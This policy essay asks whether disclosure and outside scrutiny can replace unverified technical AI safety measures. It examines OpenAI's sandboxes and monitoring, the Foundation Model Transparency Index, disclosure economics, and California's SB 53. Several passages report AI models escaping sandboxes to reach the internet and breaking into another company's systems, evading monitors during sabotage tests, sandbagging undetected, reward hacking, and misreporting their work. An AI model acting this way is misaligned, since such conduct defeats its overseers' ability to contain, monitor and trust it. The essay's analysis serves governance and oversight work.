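# Whether disclosure and external scrutiny can substitute for unavailable technical AI safety measures

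## What the question asks and why verified safety methods are missing

Disclosure and external scrutiny are two ways of managing the dangers of advanced AI when nobody can guarantee by technical means that a system is safe. Disclosure means that a developer gives information about its systems, tests, incidents or decisions to the public, a regulator or a reviewer. External scrutiny means that people the developer does not employ examine its systems, records or practices. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, lack verified technical safety measures, so lawmakers, researchers and some of these companies have turned to disclosure and scrutiny. A technical safety measure is verified if outsiders can confirm with their own tests that it prevents a given harm.

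*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of catastrophic harm. Its concerns are AI systems that help users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and systems that act with growing independence and become hard to control.

### What a developer does to make a model safe

A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of it. The developer then trains it further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) happens at this stage. If a task has a loophole, the model can score well without doing the work, and training then reinforces that behaviour. Specialists call this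 reward hacking. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's remedies include cleaning up the training tasks, partly with AI agents and partly by hand, and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit them.

Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities and misconduct. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI has also let outside organisations test its models with and without safeguards, and has let several of them read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

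Because training and testing may leave faults in place, OpenAI also limits what a model can reach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that during training, the company keeps models in sandboxes (closed computing environments with few privileges) and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. It then has its strongest models try to break out.

OpenAI also monitors its models, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system as of August 2026. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert reports a likely violation of a critical security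 boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

During training, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitors. It relies more on alignment during internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work, because the model then needs access to code, company systems and often the internet. Containment therefore loosens at the point where a mistake about alignment would start to do more harm.

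### Why none of it amounts to proof

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own record in 2026. That record covers only one company, but it shows a weakness in every layer.

In November OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during the research phase. Alignment also does not reliably improve from one version to the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, after internal tests. In a press interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company withheld it because the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

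The tests caught the problem in that case, but not in another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff used a model built for long-running tasks, they encountered failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access. That is a sensible way to learn, but the failures also showed that passing the earlier tests had been weaker evidence of safety than it looked.

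Containment has also failed. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after its models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July, but on 20 September a model in training exploited a network configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

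The findings on monitoring perhaps do the most to weaken the hope that outsiders can check what developers cannot prove. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI found that it was lower in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected (sandbagging), and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text.

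Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitor, so they show that it can but not whether it would do so uninstructed. In the company's alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol had. But a model that can hide deliberate underperformance might also pass an alignment test it should fail, so a loss of monitorability makes a good alignment score weaker evidence of good conduct.

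Outside experts worry more about the future use of Astra's architecture, a looped Transformer, than about Astra itself. Several told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until no human could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI has concluded that monitoring gets harder as capability grows, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

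The difficulty extends well beyond one developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus". Most existing AI standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones. The paper sorts the open problems by cause. Some come from missing science, some from a clash with established risk management, and the rest from organisations doing badly, or not at all, what specialists agree should be done.

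That sorting matters for disclosure because an outsider with access to the records can find out that a developer has skipped an agreed step and press it to comply. If the science is missing, the outsider can only confirm that nobody has the answer. Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions and offer their list as illustrative, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the problem comes from skipped steps and how much from missing science.

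### The documents, and OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

One kind of safety document that developers already produce is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which risks it measures, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, notes that such policies also set conditions for halting work if safeguards fall short. A company can change its framework at will. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI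 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

A system card accompanies a particular model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic account of the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a developer's systems and practices pose. A safety case goes further than either, since it has to argue for a conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. (Specialists disagree over whether a law should demand risk reports or safety cases.)

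Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Their sample objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and a list of completed tests gives no reason to change that assumption unless the developer explains why the tests are sufficient.

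A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer must argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability. OpenAI has placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so in that field it can no longer make the first argument, and the methods needed to support the other two are missing. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems, and OpenAI's statements two years later give no reason to think this has changed.

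OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

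卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. They require a document that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the document's argument, and OpenAI is to publish the findings of its investigation after a serious incident.

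These are real constraints if OpenAI applies them, but it was still introducing them when it published the list. The Indian Express points out that they cover only RL training, which leaves out internal and external deployment. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. thezvi judged that the full list would put the company far ahead of current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That seems right on the evidence above, because reviewers can't use a veto well if the tests they rely on are poor.

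### Three meanings of "substitute"

Whether disclosure and scrutiny can replace the missing methods depends on what "replace" means. In the most demanding sense, they would have to reduce risk as much as a verified method would. In a more modest sense, they would be a stopgap that lowers the risk somewhat until researchers find such methods. Relying on a stopgap assumes that researchers will find them before the systems become too dangerous for partial protection, and nobody has shown that they will.

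On another reading, scrutiny helps decide when to hold back but does not make a model safer. A reviewer's most useful finding may then be that there is too little evidence to justify going ahead. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. In August it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Its own staff made that decision, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so these cases show that a developer can hold back, but not whether an outsider could make it do so. Holding back also has a downside. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has complained about making such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

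### A simple model of detection and response

A small calculation, purely illustrative, separates these meanings. Let p be the chance that a system has a dangerous defect, d the chance that a reviewer finds the defect in time, and r the chance that someone then stops or contains the system. The risk left is

p × (1 − d × r)

If the initial risk is 10% (p), the reviewer finds 60% of defects (d = 0.6), and someone acts on half of those findings (r = 0.5), scrutiny reduces the risk by 30%, to 7%. If nobody acts on the findings (r = 0), the risk stays at 10%, the same as with no reviewer, however many defects the reviewer finds. With r at 0.5, even a reviewer who finds every defect leaves a 5% risk.

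A verified technical method would lower p itself. If one prevented nine defects in ten, matching it would require d × r to reach 0.9. Since neither number can exceed 1, each would have to be at least 0.9. A d that high would be very hard to achieve when the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

A reviewer who finds a cracked part in an aircraft can expect a mechanic to replace it. When a flaw in an AI model has no technical fix, r depends entirely on whether someone postpones the release, restricts who may use the model and for what, or cuts it off from systems it could damage. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control that stops further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this raises r only if someone with the authority to use the control gives the order.

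The formula leaves out two opposing effects. One is deterrence. A developer that expects a reviewer to find its shortcuts may take fewer of them, which lowers p before any review begins. If p fell from 10% to 8% for this reason, scrutiny would have helped even with r = 0.

The other is false reassurance. A favourable review may persuade more people to use a system, or to trust it with more, and the harm from a missed defect grows with that exposure. In the first example, scrutiny cut the risk from 10% to 7%. If exposure then rose by about 43%, the expected harm would return to its original level, and any further rise would leave people worse off than with no review. Critics have said that safety cases in older industries give false reassurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that most practitioners in those industries consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence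 that they work.

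## What companies disclose when no law compels them

An outside reviewer can find a defect only if the developer has released enough information to look for it, so voluntary disclosure limits d, the chance of detection in the calculation above. The most systematic measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score the makers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) on how much they disclose. In its third edition, apparently still the latest, ten of the 13 companies disclosed less than half of what the researchers looked for.

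### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results at release.

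The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average by almost ten points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put in, and it does not measure whether a model is safe. A developer can earn some points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it.

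The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two start-ups that sell to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' impact. Those gaps matter more for copyright, energy use and economics than for catastrophic harm. The average on risk was 32%, hardly better. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before releasing a model and published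 the results when they released it. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work, and none released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Developers often release the questions behind an ordinary ability test, but when they report "no uplift above threshold" from a test of whether a model helps with weapons, they almost never publish the test protocol or their reasons for the threshold. The paper grades claims partly on its authors' own judgement, but it also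 describes a case in which the developer was unusually open. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies evaluated the model. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

The average index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but that comparison probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, made several stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven received lower scores in 2025, including Meta (from 60 to 31) and OpenAI (from 49 to 35), while IBM and Writer received higher ones. The change of indicators affects these comparisons too.

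Better evidence of a decline comes from facts that companies once disclosed and later withheld. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. These examples show that voluntary disclosure can decline, but they are too few to show how far it has declined overall. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the 2025 average was still four points above that of the first edition in 2023. The 2025 scores cover models that were current in May of that year, so they exclude the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 and anything companies now publish because of California's SB 53.

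### Why silence should be costly, in theory

A well-known argument in economics implies that companies should disclose much more than this without any law. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Hotz and Xiao note that Paul Milgrom independently reached the same result that year.

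Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose buyers would pay 90 for firm A's product if they knew its quality, 60 for firm B's and 30 for firm C's. Buyers know these three qualities exist but not which firm has which. Firms can't lie, and disclosure costs nothing.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price if all three stay silent | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Price after A discloses | 90 | 45 | 45 |
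| Price after B discloses too | 90 | 60 | 30 |

While all three firms stay silent, buyers pay each the average, so A gains 30 by disclosing. Buyers then know that a silent firm is B or C and pay 45, which gives B a reason to disclose as well. Once B discloses, only C is silent, so buyers can infer exactly what it is selling. Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with. If he is right, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

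In practice, unravelling often does not happen. Dranove and Jin (2010) review the research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, considering why it does not and whether governments should then make disclosure compulsory. Several of Grossman's assumptions do not hold for AI safety.

Grossman assumes that anyone can easily check a seller's statement after the sale. That is true of a diamond's weight, but not of a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Given the state of testing described earlier, a developer's claim that its model is safe enough to release is much closer to the doctor's claim. Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A car maker can't prove how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a maker of bad cars would find that promise expensive. This remedy doesn't extend to catastrophes, because few if any developers could pay for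 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and paying the customer wouldn't compensate other people who were harmed.

Mixing checkable claims with uncheckable ones creates a further problem. Bertomeu and Marinovic (2011), in *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information*, model a manager who can have some facts certified but can only assert others. In their model, managers may withhold certifiable facts even if certification is free, and untruthful managers are more likely to seek certification than truthful ones. If AI developers behave similarly, a company's willingness to prove how much computing power it used is no reason to trust its claims about its model's honesty.

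Grossman also assumes that disclosure costs almost nothing. If it instead costs each firm 20, through lost secrets or legal exposure, A still discloses, because 90 minus 20 leaves 70, and it would get only 60 if all three stayed silent. But B now stays silent, because it gets 45 that way and would keep only 40 by disclosing. Unravelling stops there, and buyers can't tell B from C.

Companies have even less reason to disclose when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A company that buys a coding model gains little by paying more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. If customers bear only a tenth of the harm, the three levels of safety in the example are worth 9, 6 and 3 to them instead of 90, 60 and 30. Firm A then gains only 3 by disclosing, so all three firms stay silent if disclosure costs more than 3, even though the people at risk would value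 the information much more.

Finally, buyers must know what silence means. In the apple example, they know the seller has counted the apples. An AI developer may be silent about a risk because it found something alarming, because it never ran the test, or because nobody knows how to run a good one. It may also fear a lawsuit or want to protect a trade secret. Anthropic gave Wan and colleagues the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary. A reader can't tell from that answer whether the withheld fact is good or bad, and most of the public would never notice it was missing.

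The index gives Grossman some support where his assumptions are closer to true. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of the model's risks and may have the expertise to ask about them. Four companies are a small sample, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

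### The competition objection

Developers object that rivals can learn from what they disclose. Google told Wan and colleagues that publishing the amount of computation behind a model "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially in combination with other details, and could help attackers reverse-engineer it. Wan and colleagues reply that companies have more choice than they admit, since IBM earned every point in their index on training data, computing power and the other inputs. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million, so its secrets are probably worth less to a rival than those behind a leading model. In the index, the developers whose models probably used the most computing power were also the most secretive about it, as one would expect if trade secrets were the real reason.

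A safety reviewer needs the results of risk tests and evidence that the safeguards work. A developer can often provide these in less technical detail than it would take to explain how it trained its model, which is what rivals would like to know. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Some safety evidence depends on the training method, so reviewers need some of the information that rivals want, but this is much less than everything these companies now keep secret.

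A legal duty to disclose that applied to every developer would also remove the disadvantage of going first. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, but under an equal duty it would learn from them too. The leading developer would still reveal more than it learned, and companies beyond the law's reach could read everyone else's reports without publishing any. A legal duty is therefore a better answer to the fear of disclosing alone than to the loss of secrets.

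Critics also argue that regulation protects leading companies. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would burden smaller developers and could form a "moat" around established ones. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself written to California's governor, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

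Kimura has a point about OpenAI's interests. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company had already begun paying for stricter controls, which it said came at "great cost and delays" to its research. A law requiring the same controls of its rivals would impose an expense on them that OpenAI had already partly met. But Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and a rule that serves OpenAI's interests could still be a good one.

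SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework applies to large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the start-ups Kimura worries about would be exempt unless legislators extended the law to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. However, an exempt company with little revenue may still build a dangerous model. Most of the disputed expense comes from monitoring and security, and disclosure is much cheaper. AI21 Labs and Writer compiled their index reports within weeks and scored far above Google and OpenAI. The moat objection is therefore a fairly weak argument against reporting duties alone.

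### Anthropic's conditional readiness to pause

Competition affects what a developer does about a danger as well as what it tells people. Anthropic's first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One executive explained that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

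Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model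 can make a strong safety argument, and if its own protection falls short of theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic might still choose to stop in that case, but it hasn't promised to. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, dated July 2026.

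In the same revision, Anthropic (2026) announced measures to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making", including a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rival systems already impose a high risk, it must explain in the report how the comparison with competitors affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

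In the terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic may have raised d (detection) while lowering r (response). To use invented numbers, if better reports raised d from 0.6 to 0.8 but the weaker commitment lowered r from 0.5 to 0.3, the remaining risk would rise from 7% to 7.6%. The old promise may have been worth less than it seemed, though, since Anthropic was free to withdraw it and did.

The new policy also makes Anthropic's restraint depend partly on what its rivals disclose. Anthropic promises to match their protection only if it has strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor with a comparable model, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario applies. Only four of 13 companies publish risk tests on release, so this evidence will be hard to get from voluntary disclosure. Requiring all of the companies to report could supply some of it,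 and one company's disclosure might then oblige another to wait.

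## California's SB 53: a law that requires publication

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires some of the reporting that developers previously did voluntarily.

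### The case for transparency

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then asked a group headed by three academic and policy leaders to recommend an approach, and in June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group endorsed no particular bill but favoured a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their systems and others check it.

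Bommasani and colleagues begin with the premise that outsiders know little about developers' safety practices and pre-release tests. With more information, legislators could tell which risks need attention, and the public could hold a company to what it had published. Careful companies would get credit, which would give others a reason to catch up. Because the science of testing AI is immature, the group recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules whose results help governments decide what further rules they need.

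This last argument is a reply to people who want lawmakers to wait until the dangers are better documented. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that rules that produce evidence should not have to wait for evidence. Developers hold most of the relevant facts, so unless they are required to share them, legislators may never see the evidence that would justify a rule. The argument is strong for reporting duties, which are fairly easy to impose and repeal, but much weaker for burdensome restrictions. It also assumes that the reports contain something that could change a legislator's mind.

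Bommasani and colleagues warn that transparency does not guarantee redress. A person harmed by a model might learn from a published report what went wrong and still have no way to get compensation or make the company change. In addition to publication, the group therefore wanted independent checks on developers' safety claims, legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents.

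### What the act requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A covered company is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

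The act creates four kinds of document. Two of them go in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public | By the time of a model's release |
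| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

All four concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so separate smaller harms don't count even if their total exceeds these thresholds. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

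A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An ordinary system card is enough if it contains the required information. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

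SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally. The confidential summaries on internal use are meant to fill that gap. An earlier draft would have made the risk assessments of such models public. The act lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with legislators, but it has no similar provision for the summaries.

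SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly covers harm that has already happened. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised. Only the fourth could cover a warning sign before any harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception demonstrates such an increase. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

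Employees may still reveal facts that a developer prefers not to report. The act protects those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. The protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. An earlier draft covered contractors, but legislators removed them.

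A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers therefore learn more than they would from the answer "proprietary", which Anthropic often gave to the transparency index. But the act does not assign anyone to routinely compare the redacted version with the original.

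Finally, the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that makes a forbidden statement, fails to publish or report what the act requires, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. It does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

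### A duty to keep one's own promises

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it writes and publishes. This makes promises that were once voluntary enforceable. For example, if a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model, releasing one breaks the law.

The act sets no minimum for what the company must promise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the bill passed, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a particular test, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a release.

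Suppose one developer promises ten demanding safeguards and applies nine, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures" and does so. Only the first has broken the law, although its model is probably safer. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to promise little. The risk of public embarrassment gives it a reason to promise more, because anyone can read a vague framework, but customers may not punish a company much for vagueness.

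Developers can also change their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not say what counts as a good justification. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its current framework, but the act does little to stop the developer from adopting a weaker one.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030, a delay meant to give an auditing industry time to develop. Legislators removed the audits in response to opponents' concerns, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

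### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The new duty led to its first public dispute within about six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to keep a promise in its *Preparedness Framework*.

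Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's claim and OpenAI's response. In the group's reading, High capability in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

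OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, it had already conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. The company said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

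OpenAI's reading would excuse the company only if that belief was sound, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The same system card gives some reason to doubt the belief. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy, because the centre's experts were using the model and may have guided it.

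OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but assumed that it did because it couldn't rule this out. On autonomy, it assumed the ability was absent because it lacked evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

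OpenAI's existing measures would probably not have met that requirement. The company had been monitoring employees' use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way its framework would require for a formal report on internal safeguards. The legal question therefore depended on the meaning of one clause.

Several outsiders found the clause clear enough. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. However, Calvin had an interest in a strict reading, and Gallagher presents the Midas Project's own findings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 framework,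 also lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, with the qualifier "probably". The Midas Project's reading seems better, since OpenAI itself accepted that its text could give that impression.

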